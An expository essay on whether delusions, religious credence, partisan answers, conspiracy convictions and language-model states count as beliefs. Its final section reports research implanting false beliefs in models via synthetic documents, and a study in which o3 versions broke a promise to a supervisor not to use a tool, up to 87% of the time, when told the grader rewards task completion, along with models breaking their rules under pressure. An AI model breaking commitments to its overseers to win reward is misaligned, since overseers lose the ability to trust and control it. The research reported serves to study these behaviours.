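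The choice between theories has clearer consequences for researchers. Currie's account gives them a reason to look for a fault in how patients monitor their own imagining, while the two-factor theory gives them a reason to look for a fault in how patients evaluate evidence. They can test for both faults without deciding whether to call the result a belief. They also could not work out where to look from that decision, because, as Bortolotti points out, a state may start as an imagining and later become a belief.

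Bortolotti wanted a yes-or-no notion of belief because the law links belief, autonomy and responsibility, and a dispute about a word can have real consequences when a rule contains that word. In Clipp's example, a guest may offend her host by wearing sandals in a home where shoes are unwelcome. She would do better to ask the host than to look up "shoe" in a dictionary. Similarly, a doctor deciding whether a man with Capgras can consent to a hip operation needs to know whether the man understands the operation and whether the delusion affects his choice. He may be able to consent whether or not his delusion is a belief.

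Criminal responsibility is harder to separate from belief. Bortolotti thinks people may be less accountable for actions that a delusion motivated or that they would not have performed without it. Suppose a man with Capgras hits his wife and says he took her for an intruder. If that is true, he may have thought he was defending his home. If he knew all along that she was his wife, his excuse is much weaker. A court could avoid the word "belief", but it would still have to find out who he thought she was when he hit her.

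A general theory of delusions could not settle this, because the same man may have eaten supper with her calmly the night before. The court would need evidence about that day, such as whether he had called for help or asked her what she had done with his wife.

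## Religious and ideological convictions as a separate attitude

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks the word "belief" covers two different attitudes, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), he argues that someone who believes that the water cooler is full typically has a different attitude from someone who believes that Jesus is alive. He calls the first attitude factual belief and the second religious credence. Philosophers often use "credence" to mean a degree of belief, but Van Leeuwen does not. He developed the idea in his 2023 book *Religion as Make-Believe*. If he is right, doxasticists cannot simply cite religious convictions as beliefs that resist evidence and rarely guide action, because those convictions may not be beliefs in the relevant sense.

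Factual belief and religious credence differ in how a person relates to an idea, not in what the idea is about. A student who misread a history book may factually believe that Mao's policies did not cause famine, while a committed Maoist may have a religious credence with the same content.

### The marks of each attitude

In his 2024 review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Eric Schwitzgebel lists four marks of factual belief. The 2014 paper defines three of them in more detail.

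- It is involuntary. Someone who opens the fridge and sees beer cannot help believing that there is beer in it.
- It guides action in every setting where it is relevant. What people know about Napoleon rarely affects how they order pizza, but it would if the shop gave a discount for answering questions about him. Someone who merely imagines being Napoleon would not tell the shop so.
- It governs other attitudes, meaning that it supplies the background information for reasoning with them. People who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat go on to imagine it sinking, because they believe that marble sinks. They do not come to believe that the statue is on the seabed.
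- It is vulnerable to evidence. It tends to disappear, whether the person likes it or not, when it conflicts with what they perceive, leads to a contradiction they notice, or fails to fit with other beliefs that are vulnerable in the same way.

Religious credence lacks all four marks. People in some sense choose it, it guides them mainly in religious settings, it does not reliably inform their other attitudes, and it survives contrary evidence. It also has three marks of its own: it gives people a sense of how they should live, they freely invent further details, and it depends on the standing of special authorities. Van Leeuwen cites a study of people leaving cults in which a conflict of values, such as a guru behaving immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in 71 per cent of cases.

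Like Egan's bimagination, religious credence resembles belief in some ways and imagination in others. But Van Leeuwen specifies which features go together and says why. On his account, religious credences help to define a group, and a claim that everyone had to accept on the evidence could not set the group's members apart.

### Inside and outside a ritual

Van Leeuwen's main example comes from the Vezo of Madagascar. Rita Astuti and Paul Harris told some Vezo about a death in the context of a ritual and described a corpse to others in a naturalistic way. They then asked both groups whether the dead person could still, for example, see or think. Those who had heard about the ritual were more likely to say yes. Astuti and Harris concluded that the Vezo believe in their ancestors' power when they have tombs to build, dreams to interpret or illnesses to explain, but otherwise think of death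 as the end of a person.

On Van Leeuwen's account, a Vezo man at a funeral has a factual belief that the body is lifeless and a religious credence that his ancestor can see. The credence shapes what he says during the ritual and then stops guiding him. The factual belief guides him throughout, because even during the ritual he and the other mourners have to lift and carry a body that cannot move by itself.

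This evidence is weaker than it looks. A man can think that his ancestor's spirit sees without expecting the body to walk, so carrying the body is consistent with what he says. Astuti and Harris also compared different people's answers to different stories, rather than observing changes in one person's conduct.

In a study of Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco, all those who made a choice about charitable giving while the call to prayer was audible chose the most generous option. Fewer than half did so in the 20 minutes after it ended. Van Leeuwen finds this puzzling if the shopkeepers factually believed that God punishes selfishness, since God would presumably still be watching after the call.

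### Levy's reply: unusual content

Levy argues in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017) that beliefs about ordinary facts also depend on the setting. People with a college education in mechanics often fall back on untrained ideas when they predict how an object will move. Levy (2017) notes in a blog post that people who have studied evolution often draw conclusions that conflict with it, despite accepting the theory. He explains this by fluency, or how easily the mind processes an idea. Fluency depends partly on how hard the idea is to imagine and how closely it is tied to the person's self-image. A believer might therefore fail to act on a doctrine for much the same reason that a physicist does not calculate a ball's path before catching it.

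Van Leeuwen answers in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* (2017) that "God is watching" is easy to understand on any day of the week. Research on religion suggests that popular religious ideas spread because people find them natural to think about, unlike theologians' more obscure doctrines. This seems right, so the difficulty of the idea is a poor explanation of the shopkeepers' behaviour.

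But people can briefly forget even an easy idea. A smoker may be sure that cigarettes cause cancer and still cut down only for an hour or two after seeing a doctor. The call to prayer may likewise have reminded the shopkeepers of something they factually believed. Van Leeuwen supports his view with a meta-analysis in which reminders of religion made believers more generous, but the memory explanation fits that result just as well. To test the two explanations, researchers could remind people that God is watching while they do something plainly secular, such as filling in a tax return. If they became as generous as they are in a mosque, the reminder would matter more than the setting.

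In a 2024 exchange about the book, Levy argues that people can form religious beliefs rationally by trusting others. A student who accepts a formula from a physics professor and a churchgoer who accepts a pastor's claim that a snake talked both rely on someone they take to be competent and well-meaning. Levy adds in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) that in many cases, though far from all, the content of a religious claim explains why people do not act on it as we would expect.

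Van Leeuwen replies in *Group identity and the willful subversion of rationality* (2024) that this overlooks why people hold religious credences. He borrows a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Van Leeuwen argues that irrationality can also help people belong to a group. Someone who stays only while the evidence and the benefits favour staying will probably leave when those change, so a group has reason to prefer members whose loyalty does not depend on either.

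This may explain why a group's convictions resist evidence, but it does not show that they are a separate attitude. A member who factually believed the group's doctrines and ignored all objections would be at least as loyal as one who had only a religious credence. Van Leeuwen can answer that a state unresponsive to all objections is not a factual belief, but this follows from his definition, which a doxasticist who counts stubborn convictions as beliefs need not accept.

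### Believers who act at great cost

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne hold that religious people often believe their doctrines in the same factual way that they believe the Earth orbits the Sun. Coyne's examples in *Maarten Boudry on the nature of religious beliefs* (2016) are the creation story in Genesis and the inerrancy of the Qur'an. The best support for this view comes from people whose convictions plainly affected more than their worship, even when lives were at stake. Some parents have let a child die because they trusted prayer instead of medicine, and some suicide attackers have expected to go to paradise.

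Van Leeuwen (2015) replies that most religious people are neither fanatics, like Joan of Arc, nor people who only pretend to be committed, and that his theory is about the majority in between. He also allows for mixed cases, which he calls extremist credences. The reply is fair on this point, since a few extraordinary people cannot show what is typical. But Van Leeuwen also thinks that religious credences can motivate costly acts, because such acts prove a person's loyalty. If religious credence can explain both a believer who does nothing and one who dies for the faith, we need a way to predict which will happen.

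One way to tell factual belief from a wish to show loyalty would be to look at what people do when nobody from their group will find out. A mother who wants to show her loyalty has little reason to refuse medicine in secret, but one who factually believes that prayer works better has the same reason whether or not anyone is watching. The test would be imperfect because people also want to think of themselves as loyal.

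Less dramatic convictions can also spread beyond religious settings. In *Reasonable compartmentalization?* (2024), Helen De Cruz points to American evangelicals who deny climate change and have opposed solar panels on church buildings. Van Leeuwen agrees that religious credences often spread this way. In *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2016), Talmont-Kaminski mentions rain dances, which have a practical aim and can visibly fail. People who hold a rain dance to save their crops have to reason about how the details of the ritual affect the weather, so their conviction is open to evidence and connected with ordinary facts.

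### Doubt and the need to reconcile

Schwitzgebel accepts that religious credence exists. His example is a person who says at a Passover meal that God spared the firstborn sons but readily agrees elsewhere that the story is historically false. He doubts such people are typical, and the book gives no systematic figures on how common they are. He also thinks many attitudes fall between religious credence and ordinary belief. A father's opinion that his daughter has a great eye for fashion, for example, may be partly chosen and partly closed to evidence without being religious.

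Some of the behaviour that Van Leeuwen cites could come from ordinary uncertainty. A member of the Vineyard, an American Christian movement, got a shock from a coffeemaker and called it a demonic attack in religious settings, but elsewhere described it in more mundane terms and repaired the machine. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who was 75 per cent sure about the demon would still have good reason to check the wiring. People who pray for healing and also see a doctor may be hedging in the same way. This explanation works better here than it did for the patient who walked past the CIA agents to buy ice cream, because repairing a coffeemaker takes little effort and risks nothing if the demon is real.

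Schwitzgebel's other objection is that religious people often feel they must choose between a religious claim and a scientific one. Young-Earth creationists reject the scientific evidence that the Earth is billions of years old, and Christians who accept it tend to read Genesis as a myth or metaphor. We would expect this if both claims were candidates for the same kind of belief. Someone who only imagined that the Earth is young could also believe that it is billions of years old without feeling any need to choose.

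Van Leeuwen anticipated the case of creationists and predicts that their denial of geology is itself a religious credence, formed because geology threatens their identity. He cites Marcus Ross as an example of how little such credences affect other thinking. Ross, a young-Earth creationist, earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation about marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. But he may have believed in a young Earth all along and merely accepted the scientific dates as working premises, as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence. The dissertation suggests that he had different attitudes to the two claims, but it doesn't show which one he believed.

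### "Think" and "believe"

English speakers tend to say "I think there's beer in the fridge" but "I believe that God is a trinity". Larisa Heiphetz, Casey Landers and Van Leeuwen found this pattern among Americans in 2021, both in collections of ordinary text and in experiments where people completed sentences. They took it to suggest that people recognize two attitudes.

Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, repeated the experiments in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using the closest local equivalents of the two verbs. In one study, 344 people chose a verb for each of 25 sentences. Ten sentences were about religious claims, such as that Jesus died for human sins, and 15 were about facts, such as that Brazil is in South America. In another study, 388 people filled the gap with any word they liked.

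The remaining study, with 328 people, kept the final sentence the same and changed the story before it. Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that water is the cure, while Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is the cure. Participants then chose whether to say that each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

The table shows how strongly a religious sentence or story shifted people towards "believe". The numbers are regression coefficients, not percentages, and a larger one means a stronger shift.

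| Country | Choosing a verb | Free response | Same sentence, different story |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Thailand | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vanuatu | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Ghana | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 (not significant) |

"Believe" was not simply a sign of low confidence, since people used it no more for obscure facts than for famous ones. It was not a sign of disagreement either, since people did not use it mainly for religions other than their own. The weak result in rural Ghana may be due to chance, but Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that many people there may hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way.

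Still, a difference in wording does not necessarily reflect a difference in attitude. Levy argues that people choose the verb based on what a claim is about. The aspirin study makes this explanation less likely, but Kerry's and Terry's stories differ in more than attitude. Terry learned her view from a church and Kerry from a medical school, and "believe" may be the usual word for views learned at church. English speakers also choose between "murdered" and "assassinated" depending on who the victim was, although both words describe a deliberate killing.

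Even if people have two attitudes in mind when they choose between the verbs, they could be wrong about psychology. The experiments about Don and his wife's supposed impostor also give reason not to read too much into "believe". When Don made the claim every day, readers were about as willing to say that he "believes" it as that he "thinks" it. Either they saw his delusion as different from a religious credence, or the verbs do not reliably distinguish the two attitudes.

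### Paying partisans to be accurate

Van Leeuwen extends his theory to politics. In his 2026 summary of *Religion as Make-Believe*, he attributes part of the polarization over climate change to people treating factual questions as marks of identity. If he is right, some partisans who give a false answer in a survey may factually believe the true one.

Political scientists have tested something close to this by paying people for correct answers. In the United States, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (John Bullock and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers reduced such gaps by more than half. The gaps shrank by about 80 per cent when the researchers also paid people a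 smaller amount for admitting that they did not know. *You Cannot Be Serious* (Markus Prior and colleagues, 2015) similarly found that both money and a simple appeal to be accurate reduced partisan differences in reports about the economy.

Many of the original answers were therefore expressions of support for the respondent's own party. The effect of paying for "don't know" answers also suggests that some people had no settled belief about the deficit and had guessed in their party's favour.

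Later studies found more sincerity in partisans' answers. Adam Berinsky (2018) tried several ways of discouraging insincere answers about two rumours, that Barack Obama is a Muslim and that federal officials knew about the September 11 attacks in advance, but none made much difference. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) paid people for accurate answers and let them look up information first. Partisans preferred sources that favoured their own side, and much of the gap between the parties' answers remained. The researchers concluded that people sincerely adopt false beliefs that make their party look good. Cheering may be more common on questions about economic statistics, which few people have thought about, than on rumours people have heard many times.

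Paying people for correct answers is an imperfect test of Van Leeuwen's theory, whether or not their answers change. A woman who is sure that official statistics are fraudulent may still give the official figure because she knows it will earn her the money. And someone with a religious credence might turn the money down, since on Van Leeuwen's account people do not trade sacred values for small rewards. An answer that stays the same when money is offered could therefore express either a factual belief or an especially strong credence.

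### Conspiracy theories

In December 2016 a man drove from North Carolina to Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. He had read online that associates of Hillary Clinton were abusing children there. He walked in with a rifle, fired several shots without hurting anyone, and searched the building. He surrendered when he found no captive children, and later admitted that his information had not been completely right.

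His conviction had most of the marks of a factual belief. He travelled several hundred miles because of it, it explained his actions, and it weakened when he looked behind the doors. Polls suggested that millions of other Americans thought there was some truth in the story, but hardly any did anything comparable. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), contrasts the gunman with someone who responded by giving the restaurant a one-star review. Mercier takes this strange reaction to alleged child abuse as a sign that most people who accepted the story did not hold it the way they hold everyday beliefs.

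The others' failure to storm the restaurant is by itself weak evidence that they didn't believe the story. Storming it could get a person killed or imprisoned, and someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the story is true has good reason to stay at home. People also know about real atrocities in distant countries and do very little about them. Actions that take little effort or risk are a better guide, as with the Capgras husband and his missing-person form. Someone who lived nearby and believed the story should at least keep their own children away. If they took their family to eat there, it would be misleading to call their attitude "belief", whether or not "religious credence" is the right term.

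### How these convictions compare with delusions

The table applies the tests for belief to two kinds of delusion and to religious credence as Van Leeuwen describes it. It also has a row for control, which is one of his marks.

| Test | Religious credence | A persecutory delusion that dominates a person's life | The calm husband's Capgras delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Usually clear, though some doctrines are hard to grasp | Usually clear | Usually clear |
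| Response to evidence | Little, but it may collapse when an authority is disgraced | Usually little, though conviction can fall | It survives what his friends tell him |
| Integration | Weak outside religious settings | Strong | Weak |
| Guidance of action | Mainly in religious settings or when identity is at stake | In many settings, often through precautions | Little beyond what he says |
| Sincere assertion | Yes, usually along with others | Yes, usually alone | Yes, alone |
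| Control | Partly chosen | Not chosen | Not chosen |

The persecutory delusion is much closer to factual belief than to religious credence, except in how it responds to evidence. A patient who crosses the road to avoid a supposed assassin does so whether he is going to work, to the shops or to church. The gunman's state had the same wide effects before he searched the restaurant. But Van Leeuwen's definition of factual belief would exclude a persecutory delusion that no evidence could weaken, just as it excludes the creationist's view of geology. If Flores is right that patients can respond to evidence but something masks this capacity, many such delusions might still count as factual beliefs.

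The Capgras husband's delusion is less integrated with his other beliefs than a factual belief would be, and it guides his actions less, but it does not fit religious credence well either. No ritual or place activates it, and no group rewards him for it. Calling his wife an impostor is more likely to drive away the people he cares about. Van Leeuwen argues that religious credences resist evidence because they secure membership of a group, so that explanation does not help explain why the husband's delusion resists evidence.

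Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia is the closest match to Van Leeuwen's account of religious conviction. He describes religious people as using two maps, one for ordinary facts and one for sacred matters. Most of the Copenhagen patients similarly kept a second reality apart from the shared one. But they had not chosen it, and it did not make them part of a group, so the similar effects may have very different causes.

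### Why diagnosis exempts shared convictions

Van Leeuwen's theory seems to offer a reason why the DSM's glossary exempts convictions that a person's culture accepts. If religious people typically have religious credences and patients have something else, the exemption would reflect a real difference between their states of mind. But this cannot be the whole reason, because many religious people probably do factually believe some of their doctrines, and they should still count as healthy. Ryan (2024), in *Credo in unam credentiam*, argues that religious beliefs are standard beliefs that differ only in content.

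Levy's point about trust gives the exemption a better basis. A child who believes that the dead live on because parents and teachers say so has learned this in the same way that other children learn that the Earth is round. Whether or not the doctrine is true, nothing suggests a problem with how the child forms beliefs. But if a man becomes certain overnight that he is the Messiah, and his congregation is as alarmed as his doctor, he has not learned this from his congregation. His certainty needs another explanation, possibly illness.

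This explanation also shows where the exemption is weakest. Two people living in isolation may come to share a delusion, and someone with a persecutory delusion can now find thousands of people online who agree. How many people hold an idea matters less than whether the person got it from them or found them only after forming it.

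## What the same criteria say about language models

The tests for belief concern what a state does, not what it is made of, so we can also apply them to language models. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal settings, called weights, to improve its predictions. They then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. The program converts a user's question into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms these in many steps until it has a probability for every possible next word or part of a word.

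### Three candidates for a model's belief

Suppose a model answers "no" whenever a user asks whether penguins can fly. Someone who says that the model believes this could have any of three things in mind:

- A disposition to assert it. The model reliably gives this answer, however the user words the question.
- A readable representation. The activations differ between true and false sentences, and researchers can detect the difference. They usually do this with a probe, a small separate program that receives only the activations and predicts whether the sentence was true.
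- A representation in use. The model relies on the representation when it produces text, so changing the representation would change the answer, and perhaps also the model's design for a penguin enclosure.

A disposition to assert something is weak evidence of belief, because a model that normally says penguins can't fly will say they can if a user asks it to play a penguin pilot in a children's story. Researchers may also be able to read a representation from a model's activations that the model doesn't use, just as a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand although the child doesn't use her bones to know her age. A representation that the model does use comes closest to what functionalists mean by a belief. Researchers can test for this more directly in a model than in a patient, since they can alter the model's activations and see whether its answers change.

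### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy. On questions that the model should be able to answer, the representation mostly marks truths as true and falsehoods as false.
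- Coherence. The representation treats logically related sentences consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it does the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity. The same internal code marks truth in every subject, from geography to arithmetic.
- Use. The model relies on the representation in producing its output, in the way that people rely on beliefs.

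Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. An earlier team had built probes that seemed to do so accurately, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

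| Standard for models | Closest test for delusions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None | A delusion can be false and still be a belief |
| Coherence | Integration | Integration also covers emotional reactions |
| Uniformity | None | Clinicians cannot inspect how a patient's brain marks truth |
| Use | Guidance of action | Most of what a model does is produce text |

The accuracy criterion applies to a model's beliefs as a whole, so a single false belief doesn't violate it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this standard to Davidson's principle that we can interpret people only if we assume they are right about most obvious things. They defend uniformity across subjects on the practical ground that it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on new subjects. A person whose brain stored beliefs about physics and family in different ways would still have both, so a lack of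 uniformity is a poor reason to deny that a model has beliefs.

Three of the tests for delusions have no counterpart among the four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, so they have no test of response to evidence. They set aside whether a model's words refer to anything, so they have no test of content. They don't use sincere assertion as a test because they want a way to check whether a model's assertions are sincere.

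### Implanting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models false beliefs. They used 24 false claims, ranging from the plausible (a golfer turned down a move to a rival league) to the absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square). For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, written as if it were true. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they stated the claim in the prompt of a copy without this training, or edited a copy's weights directly.

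One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F; the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents generally used implanted claims in such tasks, as did models with the claim in their prompt, but models with edited weights mostly did not.

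The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having a second model argue against the claim for four rounds. The document-trained models usually kept the false claims, except for some of the most absurd ones, while the prompted models often abandoned theirs. In a separate test on another model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise in which models were trained to treat everything in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the claims when a user kept objecting.

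A probe for truth usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers also trained a stricter probe to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. It succeeded with most claims but failed with the most plausible ones. Its successes don't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved those claims, because the probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which included more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

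Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of belief, whereas critics of doxasticism use it to argue that delusions are not beliefs. Both have a point. A model that drops a claim at the first objection seems to have been playing along. But the claim about cakes was false and the arguments against it were good, so a model that defended it through four rounds was also failing to respond to evidence. Flores would ask whether the model could have responded. Training had already changed its answer once and could presumably change it back, but this may not count as responding to evidence, since training adjusts the weights to fit the documents whether or not they are trustworthy.

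The claim about gravity produced a conflict like those in some delusions. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Davies and Egan's explanation of isolated delusions fits this fairly well, because the training on documents never had the model compare the new law with the rest of physics.

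Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "delusion" more loosely in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, for any wrong answer that a model gives with more confidence than its average for correct answers. In one model, between 21 and 78 per cent of wrong answers to trivia questions qualified, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Models tended to repeat such answers when asked to reconsider. But someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia is only mistaken. The implanted claim about gravity is more like a delusion, because it conflicts with so much else that the model can state.

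### Whether implanted beliefs change conduct

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether an implanted belief affects whether a model keeps a promise. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. None of the versions had received safety training.

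The researchers trained one copy of each version on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies could not imitate behavior they had read about. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

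| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended heavily on what the documents said about the grader. The early version's behavior depended on this much less, perhaps because training had not yet given it a strong tendency to seek the grader's approval. This would resemble how a person's belief affects behavior only in combination with a desire. The late version may instead have absorbed the documents better, but the researchers concluded that this could not adequately explain a similar trend in their tests of coding style.

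In early trials, Højmark and colleagues found that models could state an implanted claim when asked but often failed to apply it in a task. They changed the training to make the claims come up more readily, but recall remained low in some tasks. The Capgras husband shows a similar gap between words and conduct. Researchers could test whether the model's disposition to use the claim is only being blocked by running the same task with and without a reminder that contains no new information. If the reminder changes what the model does, poor recall was probably the obstacle.

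### What models say and what they do

Several studies compare how models describe themselves with how they behave. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models rated themselves as 77.5 per cent altruistic but scored 65.6 per cent on altruistic behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own traits had little relation to how people rated their answers. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model firmly committed to following its rules but broke them under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

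These gaps are weak evidence that models lack beliefs, because people also overrate their own kindness and break promises, and they still have beliefs about the world. But the gaps suggest that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence of its state.

A better test compares a factual estimate with a decision that depends on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate session, the models had to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The researchers tested three models, one at two levels of reasoning, on four medical problems, for a total of 16 combinations.

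If the stated probabilities are the models' real beliefs, then as the probability of illness rises, the models' choices should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. The decisions should also contain no information about the patient's true condition beyond what is in the stated probability. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of illness for two groups of patients, but diagnoses illness only in the first group. If people in that group really are ill more often, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability does not.

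Choices clearly rose with stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly violated the requirement in only one. But in all 16, the decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at its higher level of reasoning. This is the reverse of the calm husband's case, in which he claims more than his conduct supports.

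Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could account for many different responses. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case, a model gave 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. The researchers inferred a number *z*, between 0 and 1, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed:

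log odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log odds of *z*

α and β are fixed for each type of decision, and β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Within one type of decision, only a difference in *z* can explain why the model treats two patients differently.

A model that believes to degree 0.3 that a patient has kidney disease should report a probability of about 30 per cent. It should choose to test the patient if its instructions are to test anyone whose probability of disease is above 20 per cent, but not if the threshold is 33 per cent. It should also accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, since the expected gain is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. It should refuse if the bet wins only two points, because it would lose 0.1 points on average.

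The most capable models came close to this pattern. Predictions from *z* put their responses in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for more than 90 per cent of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less consistent and often became more cautious when the researchers presented the same decision as a bet. But every case was a single decision about information in front of the model, so the results may not apply to long tasks.

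Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a multi-step task in which a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. Before the model began to reason, probes could decode from its activations whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100 per cent accuracy on positions not used to train them. Yet the researchers describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still moved that way. The model gave the report and made the move in separate runs, so these cases are closer to inconsistency between occasions than to knowingly acting against a belief.

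Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choices. They inserted a sentence into its written reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. Even when the model was at least 95 per cent committed to another move, this changed its preference 62.5 per cent of the time. Small targeted changes to its activations hardly ever produced the intended move, although a probe could read from the same activations how settled the choice was. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can read a representation well at a place where changing the activations gives little control over what the model does. It does not show that the representations of the key or the door had no effect on behaviour, because the researchers did not alter them.

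There is better evidence that language models use their confidence to guide what they do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured how confident four models were in their answers to 1,000 quiz questions, and then let them decline to answer. The models tended to decline when their earlier confidence was low. The researchers also altered one model's activations, and it declined less often when they aimed to raise its confidence and more often when they aimed to lower it. However, they had chosen their examples of high confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to declining, so they may have changed its tendency to decline directly, as well as its confidence in the answer.

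### What each account of belief implies

The table compares the calm husband's delusion with a capable model's estimate of a patient's risk of kidney disease and with the claim about gravity implanted in a model.

| Account of belief | The husband's delusion | The estimate of risk | The claim about gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rationality | Not a belief | Possibly a belief | Not a belief |
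| Interpretivism | Doubtful | A belief, if it predicts the model's conduct well enough | Doubtful |
| Bortolotti's looser standards | A belief | A belief, if giving reasons is enough for endorsement | Probably a belief, on the same condition |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | In between | In between, because of the missing feelings | In between at most |
| Miyazono's functions | A belief, if it involves the mechanisms for belief | A belief only if training can give a mechanism the right function | The same |
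| Clutton's felt assent | A belief, if he feels assent | A belief only if the model feels assent | The same |

The capable model's estimate meets strict standards of rationality better than the delusion does, because it depends on evidence about the patient and fits many different decisions. So someone who denies that delusions are beliefs only because they are irrational has less reason to deny that models have beliefs. But no model is perfectly rational. If a condition affects 20 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers, and half of a group smokes, the group's overall rate should be 15 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found that models' probabilities often failed to add up in this way.

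Smolin and Wilder designed their test with interpretivism in mind, and for an interpretivist, good predictions are what matters. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that models have beliefs. More predictive success would not change such a sceptic's mind, so the sceptic needs a different theory of belief.

Bortolotti's looser standards are easier for models to meet. The claim about cakes was linked to other claims, affected what the model did, and came from documents that changed its answers. The model also defended the claim in debate with supporting details. This may not amount to endorsement, because a model can produce equally fluent reasons for the opposite view. Bortolotti connects endorsement with the story people tell about their own lives, and a model may have no such story. But if a life story were essential, some people with advanced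 dementia would have no beliefs of this kind either.

For dispositionalists, whether a language model has beliefs depends largely on which dispositions count. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory, can have beliefs if only behaviour and thinking matter. They may not qualify if the role of belief has to match what psychologists discover about human minds. Schwitzgebel's stereotype includes feelings, such as the skater's shudder at thin ice, so even a very consistent model may match it only in part.

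*AI Wellbeing* also argues that language agents have beliefs because they store English sentences in memory and these sentences cause them to act in certain ways. But the stored sentence "you are a pirate" would also affect what an agent does, and acting on it would normally be pretence. We still have to look at how the agent uses its stored sentences to decide which ones are beliefs.

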